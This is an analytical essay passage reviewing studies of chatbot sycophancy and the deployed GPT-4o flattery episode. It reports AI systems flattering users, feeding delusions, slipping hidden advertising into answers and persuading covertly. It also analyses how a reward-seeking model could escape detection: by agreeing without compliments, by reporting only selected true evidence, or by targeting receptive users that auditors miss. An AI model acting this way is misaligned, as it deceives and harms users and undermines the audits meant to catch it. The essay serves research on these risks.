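People react badly to some forms of sycophancy. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) asked people to read conversations between a chatbot and someone else, then rate the chatbot. From these ratings, they identified three components of sycophancy: *uncritical agreement* (supporting the user's view without questioning it), *obsequiousness* (excessive flattery and obvious eagerness to please) and *excitement* (enthusiasm about the conversation).

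The table shows each component's correlation with trust and with willingness to use the chatbot. A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship, and −1 or 1 means a perfect one. The two figures in each cell come from separate samples of 291 and 295 people.

| Perceived behavior | Correlation with trust | Correlation with willingness to use the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Uncritical agreement | −0.01 and 0.02 | 0.01 and 0.07 |
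| Obsequiousness | −0.26 and −0.34 | −0.18 and −0.23 |
| Excitement | 0.24 and 0.25 | 0.29 and 0.32 |

Readers trusted a chatbot less when it seemed to be trying to win someone over, but not when it agreed with everything. Uncritical agreement was also almost unrelated to how good they thought the chatbot's information was. Yet they noticed the agreement easily. In the first sample, they rated uncritical agreement at 4.46 out of 5 for chatbots told to be sycophantic and 2.70 for those told to challenge the user.

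The near-zero correlations may hide a benefit of agreement, because chatbots that agree a lot also tend to flatter. The published correlations can be used to compare chatbots that seem equally obsequious, and among these, greater agreement goes with higher trust (correlations of about 0.19 and 0.23). A system that learned from users' trust could therefore benefit by dropping the compliments and continuing to agree.

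These are only correlations, so distrust may have made readers more likely to describe a chatbot as obsequious. The readers were also judging flattery aimed at someone else, and people may find it harder to recognize flattery aimed at themselves.

In *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, Sun and Wang (2025) tested the same distinction on people who were themselves talking with a chatbot. The 224 participants each discussed self-driving cars with one of four versions of GPT-4o. Two versions praised the user and two had a neutral tone. In each pair, one version adapted its opinion to the user's and the other kept presenting both sides.

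When the chatbot was full of praise, people rated it as less authentic if it adapted to their opinion (3.55 out of 7) than if it stayed balanced (4.03). When its tone was neutral, they rated it as more authentic if it adapted (4.09) than if it stayed balanced (3.71). Sun and Wang estimate that higher perceived authenticity led to more trust and a stronger intention to keep using the chatbot.

Participants' comments help explain the reversal. Several who talked with the version that both praised and agreed called it insincere, and one compared it to a "yes man." But one person who talked with the neutral version that adapted noticed that it agreed with him, thought this was because his arguments were good, and took it as evidence that he was right. The neutral version that adapted was also the most likely to leave people's original opinion intact or stronger, at 73 percent of cases, compared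 with 57 percent for the neutral, balanced version.

The test probably made the chatbot's change of opinion unusually easy to notice. Every version began with a balanced overview of self-driving cars, so users could see it abandon that position after they gave their view. A chatbot that already had information about a user's opinions could agree from the start. But the conversations lasted less than six minutes on average, which gave people little time to become suspicious.

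### Why factual questions produce a different result

*Flattering to Deceive* (Carro, 2024) reports the largest drop in use among these experiments. Carro asked 100 people three factual questions, such as the month in which Napoleon died. They first gave their own answer, then consulted either ordinary ChatGPT or a version instructed to agree with whatever they said, and then gave a final answer. They had to consult the chatbot on the first question but could choose whether to use it on the other two.

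Of the 50 people with ordinary ChatGPT, 47 used it and followed its answers on all three questions, compared with 29 of the 50 with the agreeable version. Reported trust rose in the first group and fell in the second.

That is a drop of about 38 percent in continued use within half an hour. If the whole drop came from people who noticed the sycophancy and stopped relying on the chatbot, the product q × e in the break-even inequality was about 0.38. The earlier example assumed only 0.1 for a lie that users catch at once. At 0.38, blatant sycophancy about simple facts would be a very bad strategy for a system that values future use.

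Carro's result differs from those of Cheng and colleagues partly because her participants wanted a correct answer, and a chatbot that repeats their guess adds nothing. They could sensibly stop consulting it even if they didn't feel deceived. Users discussing a conflict, by contrast, may want approval itself.

The behavior was also much cruder than ordinary sycophancy. Carro acknowledges that the model exaggerated its agreement, so its tone may have made users as suspicious as its answers did. She excluded 70 further submissions, including some in which the customized chatbot gave accurate answers instead of agreeing. Real sycophancy is less consistent, and a chatbot that wrongly agreed only occasionally would be harder to catch.

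Sun and Wang's results fall between the two. Their participants discussed self-driving cars, a matter of opinion, so they couldn't look up whether the chatbot was right, but they had less reason to want personal reassurance than people describing a quarrel. They objected mainly to praise that made the chatbot's agreement look insincere.

### Distrust without leaving

Carro's experiment also shows that people can distrust a chatbot and keep using it. Half of each group learned the correct answer after each question. Of the 25 people who had the agreeable chatbot and were not shown the correct answers, 16 used it and followed it on all three questions. Fifteen of those 16 nevertheless said its responses were not reliable or accurate, and 12 said this was because it tended to agree with them.

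They had therefore noticed the sycophancy and distrusted the chatbot, but kept using it. They may have done so partly because the task was short and nothing important depended on their answers. Participants who followed a chatbot that agreed with them were also keeping their original guess, so their behavior doesn't necessarily show that the chatbot influenced them. But a company that measured only continued use would have missed their distrust.

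A warning can reduce users' trust in a chatbot without reducing its influence on them. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people talk to a flattering version of GPT-4o about a real conflict. Some saw no label, and the others saw one of three banners throughout the conversation. The first said only that the chatbot was an AI, the second added that it might agree with users even when they were wrong, and the third also mentioned harm to relationships and well-being.

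Telling people that the chatbot was an AI had no detectable effect. The two stronger warnings lowered trust in its integrity by 0.16 to 0.18 standard deviations and willingness to return by 0.11 to 0.15. In the earlier live experiment, flattery had raised willingness to return by about 0.3, so the warnings offset perhaps a third to a half of that increase. The comparison is rough because the samples were different.

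The warnings did not reliably change how right people thought they were or how willing they were to repair the conflict. They also did not make people feel less understood. The researchers suggest that flattery may work by making people feel understood, while a warning affects only their considered opinion of the chatbot. They also cite earlier research in which flattery influenced people who recognized that it was insincere.

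The banner warned people that the chatbot might wrongly agree with them, but not that it had done so in their case, and many may have assumed that the problem affected other users. Showing them that an answer they received was false should have a larger effect.

### After a falsehood comes to light

Research on people suggests that a proven lie does more lasting damage to trust than selfish behavior alone. In *Promises and Lies* (Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow, 2006), participants played a game in which they repeatedly decided whether to trust a partner with money. A series of trustworthy actions could restore trust after a partner had behaved in an untrustworthy way, but trust never fully recovered if the partner had also deceived them, even after an apology, a promise to change and consistently good behavior.

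This supports the long-horizon argument if users recognize a falsehood as a lie. If they take it for an honest mistake by the model, a run of good answers may restore their trust. A model that deceives only occasionally could then recover much of the trust it loses.

Most experiments with AI reveal errors rather than intentions. In the shopping test by Liang and colleagues, users of the chatbot trained on immediate ratings were much less satisfied once they learned how their purchases had turned out. The test ended there, so it doesn't show whether they would have used the same chatbot for their next purchase.

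In Carro's experiment, people who saw the correct answers reported significantly less trust in the agreeable chatbot than before the task. Those who didn't see them made critical comments, but their trust ratings didn't change significantly. Seeing the correct answers therefore seems to have strengthened people's distrust, but it had less effect on their behavior. By subtraction, 13 of the 25 people who saw the answers used and followed the chatbot throughout, compared with 16 of the 25 who didn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance in groups this small.

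Carro cites a 2023 study by Dhuliawala and colleagues in which confidently wrong answers severely eroded users' trust, which then recovered very slowly. A chatbot that bluffs may therefore lose more trust than one that admits uncertainty, if users find out that it was wrong. *Politeness cannot make up for robots' errors* reports experiments in which people rated robots for enjoyment, satisfaction and trust, and courtesy did not compensate for mistakes.

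People may also be less forgiving toward an AI than toward one another, as they seemed to be in Anwar and Georgalos's repeated game. But those players' only reason to keep cooperating was the points they would earn, whereas a user who relies on a chatbot for work has more to lose by leaving.

Users who abandon a deceptive model may still stay with the company that makes it. Carro asked people who had used the agreeable chatbot whether they would continue to use language models, and most said yes. Thirty-eight percent said they would do so under different conditions, such as with standard ChatGPT, because they blamed the customized version or its instructions. In a real service, such users might keep their subscriptions and switch to another of the company's models. The deceptive model would then lose reward only if the company tracked which version they had abandoned.

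## Influence that users do not notice, or notice too late

The users who lost trust in these experiments had noticed something, such as extravagant praise or an answer they knew was wrong. Other kinds of influence leave no such evidence. Detection can fail in at least six ways, and each reduces the expected loss in the break-even inequality, q × e × d^T × V, where q is the chance of detection, e is the chance that the user leaves, d^T is the discount for delay and V is the value of the relationship.

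| What goes wrong | Example | What it weakens |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can check the claim | A chatbot tells a user that they have had a spiritual revelation | q |
| The harm comes late | A student learns a wrong method and fails an exam two years later | d^T |
| The user can't trace the harm to the system | An employer rejects an applicant whose chatbot slipped an advertisement into the cover letter | q |
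| The user has come to approve | A user suspects the chatbot of flattery but still believes it | e |
| Only a small group suffers | Encouragement that is harmless for most people feeds one user's delusion | q × e, averaged over all users |
| The slant shows only across many conversations | A chatbot tells one user that films are getting longer and another that they are getting shorter | q |

The cover letter is based on a real case. In *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) had people use a chatbot that worked product placements into its answers. The chatbot wrote one participant a cover letter that praised the design service Canva. The participant noticed and objected, but an applicant who sent the letter might never have heard from the employer and not known why.

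People can also carry an AI's mistakes into decisions they later make alone. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, participants classified tissue samples with advice from an AI that was wrong about certain samples, then classified more without it. A warning about AI error made them less likely to repeat the AI's mistakes. Without the warning, they might have taken those mistakes for their own judgment.

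Harm may come late because the influence behind it builds slowly. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* reports that participants' bias rose from 50.5 to about 55.3 percent as they repeatedly interacted with a biased AI.

Users who become suspicious of a chatbot may keep using it. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) mentions two men who had long conversations with chatbots. These conversations led one to believe that he was trapped in a false universe and the other that he had made a mathematical discovery. Both came to suspect that the chatbot was flattering them, but their delusions continued.

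If flattery pleases everyone a little but seriously harms only one user in a thousand, the penalty is small even if every harmed user notices at once and leaves. Suppose each relationship is worth 50 times one week's reward. The average loss is then a twentieth of a week's reward per user, so flattery increases total reward if it gains more than that from the average user. At a billion users, it would seriously harm a million people. A system can earn still more reward by flattering only the people who welcome it, as one model learned to do when 2 percent of its simulated users were vulnerable.

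Batista and Griffiths (2026) note in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* that a chatbot is likely to agree whether a user asks if films are getting longer or if they are getting shorter. Each user sees one plausible answer, and only someone who compared the two would notice the contradiction.

### A perfect reasoner and a flattering chatbot

Chandra and colleagues asked whether flattery could mislead even someone who reasons perfectly. They simulated a user who wants to know whether vaccines are safe and starts out 50 percent sure. In the simulation, vaccines are safe. Each conversation has 100 rounds of four steps:

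1. The user states an opinion, chosen at random in proportion to their beliefs. A user who is 70 percent sure that vaccines are safe says so 70 percent of the time.
2. The chatbot privately looks at two new pieces of evidence, such as the day's headlines. Each has a 60 percent chance of pointing to safety. If vaccines were dangerous, the chance would be 40 percent.
3. The chatbot reports one piece. An impartial reply picks one at random and reports it truthfully. A flattering reply gives whatever best supports the opinion the user just stated, even if the chatbot has to invent it.
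4. The user updates their beliefs by the rules of probability.

At first, the user assumes that every reply is impartial. Each reply that points to danger therefore multiplies the user's odds that vaccines are dangerous by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and each reply that points to safety divides those odds by 1.5. Once the replies pointing to danger outnumber those pointing to safety by 12, the user is over 99 percent sure that vaccines are dangerous. Chandra and colleagues call this a catastrophic delusional spiral, because a person that confident might cancel a vaccination.

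They ran 10,000 conversations at each of 11 rates of flattery, from 0 to 100 percent. When every reply was flattering, half the users became 99 percent sure of the false claim. The chatbot gave them evidence for whatever they happened to say first, which made them more likely to say it again, but it had no plan to convince them of the claim.

The table shows the share of users who reach 99 percent confidence in the false claim. The 50 percent figure comes from the paper, and the others are approximate calculations based on the paper's settings.

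| Share of replies that flatter | Chatbot may invent evidence | Chatbot reports only true evidence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| Half | 31% | 6% |
| All | 50% | 15% |

Chandra and colleagues cite tests in which leading models were sycophantic 50 to 70 percent of the time, as a rough guide to real systems. In their simulations, even a 10 percent rate of flattery produced significantly more false certainty than an impartial chatbot did, whether or not the chatbot could invent evidence. A chatbot that invented evidence at random, regardless of the user's opinion, misled fewer users than the flattering one, so the feedback between the user's opinion and the chatbot's replies does harm beyond that of the false statements.

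In another version, the user knew that the chatbot might flatter them and estimated from its replies how often it did. This greatly reduced false certainty. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports that the chart of false certainty runs only to 1.5 percent for these users, compared with 60 percent for unsuspecting ones. The rate was still significantly higher than with an impartial chatbot when 10 to 50 percent of replies were flattering. Above about 60 percent it fell, because users could quickly tell what the chatbot was doing, which made constant flattery easier to catch than moderate flattery.

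A warning seems to help real people much less than it helps the simulated user, which applies the warning to every reply and calculates exactly how much to discount that reply. In the warning-label experiment, the warning lowered people's trust in the chatbot but did little to reduce its influence on them.

The simulation also leaves out much that protects people, such as friends, other websites and strong prior knowledge. The Decoder's *Sycophantic AI chatbots can break even ideal rational thinkers, researchers formally prove* points out that the simulation establishes a possible mechanism, but not how often real users end up deluded.

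### Why selected truths leave nothing to catch

A chatbot limited to true evidence can choose what to report only when the two pieces disagree, which happens in 48 percent of rounds. That choice is enough to support a false belief. If a user has become sure that vaccines are dangerous and says so every round, at least one of the two pieces still points to danger in 64 percent of rounds, and a chatbot that always flatters reports that piece.

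If vaccines were dangerous, an impartial chatbot would report danger 60 percent of the time. A user who believes they are dangerous therefore sees almost exactly what they would expect if they were right. They would need nearly 1,200 replies to have an 80 percent chance of distinguishing that rate from the one they actually see.

Checking the chatbot's sources doesn't reveal the deception, because every report is true and the user never sees the evidence that the chatbot left out. Chandra and colleagues found that, among users who knew about flattery, a chatbot limited to true statements produced false certainty even more effectively than one that could make things up. They suggest that selected facts are harder to detect statistically than invented ones.

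A filter that removes false statements can make the remaining deception harder to detect. It is still worth having because it greatly reduces harm to unsuspecting users. But if a long-horizon reward punishes only the falsehoods that users discover, a system can avoid most of the penalty by misleading users with selected true statements.

### More confidence without more knowledge

Batista and Griffiths tested a similar idea with 557 people. They first analyzed what happens when a chatbot takes its examples from the user's hypothesis instead of from the world. If users give rule A a 30 percent chance at the start, their average belief in it stays at 30 percent no matter how many examples they see. But each user becomes more confident in one rule, because they treat the examples as independent evidence.

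In the experiment, participants tried to discover a hidden rule about sets of three numbers, which was that all three were even. They all first saw 2-4-6. In each of three rounds, they guessed the rule, said how confident they were, and received another example from OpenAI's GPT-5.1. Someone who guessed "numbers that rise by two" might next see 8-10-12, which fits both the guess and the real rule and so doesn't help distinguish them.

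| How the chatbot chose its examples | Discovered the rule | Average change in confidence (on a 100-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Random sets of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instruction about choosing examples | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The chatbot without special instructions performed about the same as the one told to confirm people's guesses. Its users became more confident, although about 94 percent of them failed to find the rule. People given random examples found the rule five times as often, but those examples also showed them that their guesses were wrong.

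About 16 percent of people who received random examples stopped before giving a final confidence rating, the highest share of any group, compared with 2 percent of those whose examples fitted their guesses. Batista and Griffiths don't establish why. If people left because the examples frustrated them, the most informative chatbot drove away the most users, in a task that took about five minutes. The missing ratings also make the exact changes in confidence less certain.

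The task was abstract and had low stakes, and the researchers didn't measure whether participants would use the chatbot again. Still, the study shows that an ordinary model can mislead people without making a false statement or being instructed to flatter them.

### Novices who can see that something is wrong

In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) tested whether users recognize bad advice when they can see failures. They recruited 24 students who knew the basics of machine learning. Each student tried to improve two faulty programs, one with a chatbot that confirmed their mistaken ideas and one with a chatbot that corrected them. Each program contained four planted errors, such as data in which one group was ten times as large as the other.

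Students achieved an average of 49 percent of the possible improvement with the correcting chatbot and 5 percent with the agreeable one. The 5 percent was not significantly different from no improvement. Students asked both chatbots a similar proportion of mistaken questions and relied on them about equally often, but the agreeable one more often led them to use irrelevant or wrong code.

The students could run a function that showed how well their program performed. Even so, they rated the two chatbots about equally helpful and reliable, and 71 percent said they noticed no difference. One student spent several turns debugging irrelevant code after the agreeable chatbot endorsed their idea, and later explained, "when I don't know, I just follow the chatbot."

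This weakens the assumption that users soon catch bad advice about code. An expert may see that the advice was wrong, but a novice sees only that the program still works badly, and may blame the task's difficulty or their own lack of skill. For novices, q can be low even when the failure is immediate and measurable.

The study's design partly explains the size of the gap. A hidden model, which had the solutions, identified each student's misconceptions and passed them to both chatbots, so the correcting chatbot had an advantage over an ordinary one. With only 24 students, the study could also have missed a modest difference in ratings. Frequent chatbot users lost less from the agreeable version, which suggests that experience may offer some protection.

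### Writing tools that change the writer's mind

Users may be even less watchful with a tool that seems only to help them express their own views. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch et al., 2023) describes an experiment in which 1,506 people were asked to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, while the others had an assistant based on GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, that suggested how to continue their sentences. The researchers had secretly set up the assistant to favor one side.

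Afterwards, 45 percent of people who wrote with the assistant that favored social media said it was good for society, compared with 35 percent of those who wrote alone. The two assistants had small effects, shifting opinions toward the views they favored by 0.22 and 0.19 standard deviations. Accepting text to save time can't fully explain the shift, since even people who took four to six minutes wrote posts that leaned toward the assistant's view.

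Ten percent of people who shared the assistant's view noticed that its suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 30 percent of those who disagreed with it. People were less likely to notice a slant toward their own view, which is the kind of slant that a system rewarded for pleasing them would learn.

Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* describes a follow-up study, published in March 2026, of more than 2,500 people writing about topics such as the death penalty and voting rights for felons. People who saw biased suggestions ended up almost half a point closer to the AI's position on a five-point scale. This was true even of those who accepted none of its text. About three-quarters of the people with AI help called the suggestions reasonable and balanced. A disclaimer that the AI could make mistakes did little to prevent the shift.

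These experiments measured opinions soon after one writing task, so they don't show how long the change lasts. If it lasts, people may later defend the new opinion as their own and see no reason to hold the assistant responsible.

### Sponsored advice

Hidden advertising is a useful test because most people object to it. In a survey of 48 people described in *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026), 65 percent called advertisements in chatbot answers unacceptable and 4 percent called them acceptable. A chatbot that relied on hidden advertising might lose many users with such views if they reliably noticed it.

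Tang and colleagues found that many people do not notice advertising in a chatbot's answers. Their 179 participants used a chatbot with no advertisements, one with unlabeled advertisements in its answers, or one with labeled advertisements. About half of those shown the label said they hadn't seen it. With GPT-4o, participants rated answers with unlabeled advertisements as more credible and helpful than answers without any, and some mistook the advertisers' links for references. Once they learned about the advertising, participants called it manipulative, and some said they felt tricked.

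Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, measured both what people chose and what they noticed. They had 2,012 regular e-book readers pick a book from a large catalogue, using a search page or a chatbot powered by one of five leading models. The researchers randomly made a fifth of the books "sponsored," so people choosing at random would pick one about 20 percent of the time.

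After choosing, participants said whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the system had favored. The last column gives the average share of the books they named that were sponsored, counting people who noticed no bias as zero.

| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Identified the promotion |
|---|---|---|
| Search page lists them near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
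| Chatbot shows them first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot tries to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot tries to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot tries to persuade and hides that it is doing so | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Only 22 percent of people noticed any bias when the chatbot tried to persuade them, and only 15 percent did when it also tried to hide this. The labels did not significantly reduce the chatbot's influence. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people noticed the label but did not connect it with the chatbot's arguments.

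Much of the influence seems to have come from what the chatbot held back. It gave sponsored books longer descriptions and raised doubts about the alternatives. Customers were more likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot did more to play down the alternatives, although the researchers didn't vary these tactics separately. The chatbot rarely made up claims, which customers could have checked. They are less able to notice that it never wrote an enthusiastic description of a different book.

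Participants could keep their book or take a dollar instead, and could change their minds after the researchers revealed which books were sponsored. In the versions with persuasion, the share keeping the book then fell by about 5 percentage points, from roughly a third, so about one in seven of those who had kept it gave it up.

If the same proportions applied to leaving a service, q × e would be about 0.22 × 0.14, or 0.03. The comparable figure for blatant agreement about simple facts was about 0.38. But giving up a book differs from leaving a chatbot, and people may react more strongly after discovering repeated manipulation than after the single session Salvi and colleagues studied.

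One result is more encouraging for the long-horizon argument. At least with these instructions, the models couldn't hide their influence without losing much of it. Compared with showing sponsored books first, persuasion raised those books' share of choices by 34 percentage points when the chatbot didn't hide it and by 14 when it did. Concealment reduced this effect by about 60 percent, while the share of people who noticed bias fell by only about a third.

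People may also resist more when they suspect a particular motive. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that chatbots were less able to talk people out of economic misconceptions when people perceived them as politically biased. The chatbot was arguing for economists' consensus view, so distrust also made people less likely to correct their mistakes.

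### What outsiders can detect

Researchers, journalists and competitors can detect some deception that individual users miss. An auditor's main advantage is being able to ask the same question while posing as different users. In the vaccine simulation, a chatbot that always flatters with true evidence reports evidence of safety 84 percent of the time to a user who says vaccines are safe, but only 36 percent of the time to one who says they are dangerous. An auditor who compares the replies to both can expect to detect the difference after about 17 replies to each, whereas a user who holds only one opinion would need nearly 1,200 replies to become suspicious.

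An auditor can make this comparison without knowing whether vaccines are safe, because an impartial chatbot's choice of evidence shouldn't depend on the opinion of the person asking. The method can therefore also reveal flattery on questions where nobody knows the right answer, although it can't show which of the two replies is closer to the truth.

Batista and Griffiths cite two outside studies that found frequent sycophancy. Fanous and colleagues found it in 58 percent of cases across medical and mathematical questions. In about 15 percent of cases, models changed a correct answer to a wrong one after the user disagreed. Wang and colleagues found that a statement such as "I believe the answer is X" led models from seven families to agree with wrong beliefs 64 percent of the time on average.

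Such tests work best for short questions. Some influence develops over weeks, and finding it may require records from real users. PPC Land reports that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, analyzed the chat logs of Allan Brooks, the man who believed he had made a mathematical discovery. The chatbot agreed with Brooks in 86 percent of exchanges and flattered him in 91 percent. Analyses like this depend on users being willing to share private conversations, usually after something has gone badly wrong. Journalists depend on such users too, and milder harm attracts less attention.

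Auditors also have to imitate the right users. If a model deceives only the 2 percent of people who seem most receptive, 100 tests with randomly chosen profiles would include about two such people. Auditors would need to guess which characteristics the model responds to, or see enough real conversations to find out.

Hidden advertising is difficult to audit for a different reason. An outsider who sees a chatbot praise a book can't easily tell a paid recommendation from an unpaid one. Salvi and colleagues could measure hidden advertising because they had chosen the sponsored books themselves. They note that auditing such a system is hard without access to its objectives, constraints and logs, and they suggest independent audits of the hidden instructions that companies give their models. A company that profits from the practice has little reason to allow such audits voluntarily.

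Competitors have a commercial reason to expose one another's faults, but a weaker one when they share those faults. A company that publicized a rival's sycophancy would invite the same test of its own product. All seven model families that Wang and colleagues tested often agreed with false beliefs, and Salvi and colleagues found no significant differences in persuasiveness among their five models.

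Publishing an audit's results can raise q for many users at once, but people who know about a problem in general may still respond the same way to the next flattering answer, and the model changes only if its developer acts. Laws could require outside testing, but transparency rules often require something simpler. Since August 2026, for example, the European Union's AI Act has required that people be told when they are interacting with an AI. According to PPC Land, that obligation doesn't cover bias in how the system selects its answers.

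## What happened in deployed chat products

In late April 2025, OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT that flattered users so much that the company withdrew it within days. OpenAI published two explanations, and *The New York Times* later interviewed more than 40 current and former employees about ChatGPT's effects on vulnerable people. These accounts describe which measures of user behavior favored the flattering version and why OpenAI withdrew it.

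### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The update changed GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on several reward signals at once, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

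OpenAI didn't give the weights in its account, but a modest change in them could have this effect. Suppose a flattering answer scores 1 point lower than an honest one on the primary signal and 3 points higher on users' ratings. If the ratings have 20 percent of the weight, the flattering answer loses 0.8 points and gains 0.6, so training favors the honest answer. At 30 percent, it loses 0.7 and gains 0.9, so training favors the flattering one.

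OpenAI writes that, besides complimenting users, the new version validated doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. In *7 posts tagged “sycophancy”*, the software developer Simon Willison cites a user who proposed selling excrement on a stick. ChatGPT called the idea genius and, according to the user, advised investing $30,000 in it.

OpenAI finished releasing the GPT‑4o update on Friday, April 25. By Sunday night it was changing the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promised to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This supports the long-horizon argument because OpenAI blamed the flattery on a reward that covered too little time.

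The *Times* investigation complicates that explanation. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that OpenAI had tested several candidate versions on some of its users. One version, known internally as HH, stood out and became the April update. Users preferred its answers and, according to four employees, were more likely to return to it daily.

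OpenAI trained the model partly on immediate ratings, then chose which version to release partly by whether people returned. The sycophantic version did better on both measures. Rewarding long-term satisfaction would not have prevented the release if OpenAI had measured satisfaction by daily return.

Before the release, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought the HH update felt off because it was too eager to keep conversations going and validated users in extravagant language. OpenAI says its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, but three employees told the *Times* that the team had set up a chat channel to discuss it. According to both OpenAI and the *Times*, the company released the update because the results from users were good.

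### Why a version that kept users failed in public

Daily return may still have been too short-term a measure. Most platform tests last two weeks or less, and neither OpenAI nor the *Times* says how long this one ran. Users who enjoyed HH in a short test might have left months later, after acting on its bad advice.

Later events are weak evidence against this explanation. The version that OpenAI restored, called GG, dated from late March and was also sycophantic. It was one of the "last couple of" updates that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had complained were too flattering. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that a series of updates in early 2025 increased ChatGPT's use, and that some people returned daily for hours at a time through the spring and summer. But there was no control group during these months, so a slow loss of other users could have gone unnoticed.

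Another explanation is that people like flattery only in small doses. *Sam Altman says OpenAI will fix ChatGPT's 'annoying' new personality* (Nolan, 2025) quotes the journalist Kelsey Piper, who called the episode "a New Coke phenomenon." Coca-Cola introduced a sweeter formula in 1985 after it won taste tests, then brought back the old one when customers protested. Piper guessed that flattering answers win side-by-side comparisons but users hate flattery once it is everywhere.

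This would explain why users preferred HH's answers in comparisons, but not why they were more likely to return to HH, since people who use a chatbot every day see more than a brief sample of its answers. Complaints began almost immediately after the release. If most users tired of the flattery that quickly, even a week-long test should have found fewer of them returning.

The complaints and the test results are easier to reconcile if they came from different people. The *Times* describes the critics as OpenAI's most vocal users. A version of the chatbot can get users to return more often on average while annoying a minority, and that minority can fill social media with embarrassing examples.

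The timing also suggests that OpenAI responded more to reputational damage than to users leaving. Within two days it had decided to withdraw the update, and only about one in fifteen monthly subscribers would have reached a renewal date in that time. OpenAI says it was monitoring early usage as well as feedback, so a sudden drop in use could have contributed, but neither account mentions one.

Reputation therefore worked here, and much faster than retention could have, because even people who had never used the product could recognize the flattery from a screenshot. Quiet agreement with someone's account of a family quarrel would not have caused the same embarrassment. Public pressure led OpenAI to go back to GG, which removed the most obvious flattery but left a version that Altman considered too sycophantic.

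After restoring the old version, OpenAI also promised to add tests for sycophancy and to block releases over behavior problems even when the results from users look good. Such a rule can catch flattery that users enjoy, which a longer reward horizon might miss.

### Users who wanted the old model back

In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking. Many users protested. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, reports that within days OpenAI CEO Sam Altman promised to keep GPT-4o available to paying customers. OpenAI (2026) later explained that some of these customers needed more time to move their work to the new model and preferred GPT-4o's conversational style and warmth.

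Under public pressure, OpenAI made ChatGPT less flattering in April, then in August brought back a model that some users loved for its warmth. Many of these users may have wanted only a friendlier tone, which isn't deceptive. But responding to users' complaints won't necessarily make a company's product more honest, because users also complain when they lose an agreeable model.

In October, the head of ChatGPT declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, an accompanying memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5 percent before the end of the year. By then, customers could choose a personality for the chatbot, such as "friendly" or "candid."

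OpenAI's figures suggest why harm to a few people has little effect on such a target. It estimated that 0.07 percent of users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, though ChatGPT didn't necessarily cause them. If all of these people had left, the loss would have been only about one seventieth of the increase in users that the memo asked for. The *Times* found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to a hospital and three died.

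OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, saying only 0.1 percent of users still chose it each day. That figure probably understates how many people liked the model, since free users had lost access months earlier. Quiroz-Gutierrez estimates the 0.1 percent could be about 100,000 people. Some of them tried to build their own copies of the model with the access OpenAI still sold to software developers.

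The retirement shows that a company can withdraw a product that its most attached users want to keep, but not that honesty had become more profitable. OpenAI said it had made its newer models warmer and added more ways to customize their style, so it was also trying to keep these customers.

### Companion apps

Attachment is central to companion apps, which offer a chatbot as a friend or romantic partner. One of the earliest, Replika, used OpenAI's technology in 2020. Its former head of AI told the *Times* that many users fell in love with their chatbots. When Replika began to charge for erotic messages, distressed users wrote that they needed their companions to manage depression, anxiety or suicidal thoughts. Someone who depends on a chatbot has a strong reason to keep using it even after catching it saying something false.

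Some people also return after deciding to stop. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) against OpenAI cites a Drexel University study of teenagers' online posts about their use of AI companions. The posts described all six components of behavioral addiction, including withdrawal and relapse, and a company that tracks retention would count a user who relapsed as a returning customer.

Heavy use of a general-purpose chatbot can also accompany harm. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology recruited 981 people to use ChatGPT daily for a month. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Lonely people may use chatbots more, so this doesn't prove that ChatGPT harmed them. But a reward for frequent use would have given the most credit for conversations with the people who were, on average, doing worst.

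None of these studies compares an honest companion with a deceptive one, so they can't show which would keep its users longer. They do suggest that users may be especially unlikely to leave a companion after discovering a deception.

### Costs that arrive through the courts

A lawsuit can penalize a company for deception even if its users are satisfied. By November 2025, OpenAI faced five suits over users' deaths. One came from the parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who had discussed suicide with ChatGPT for weeks before he killed himself. In June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue the company. PPC Land (2026) reports that the state seeks up to $10,000 for each violation of its consumer protection law, plus damages and some of OpenAI's profits.

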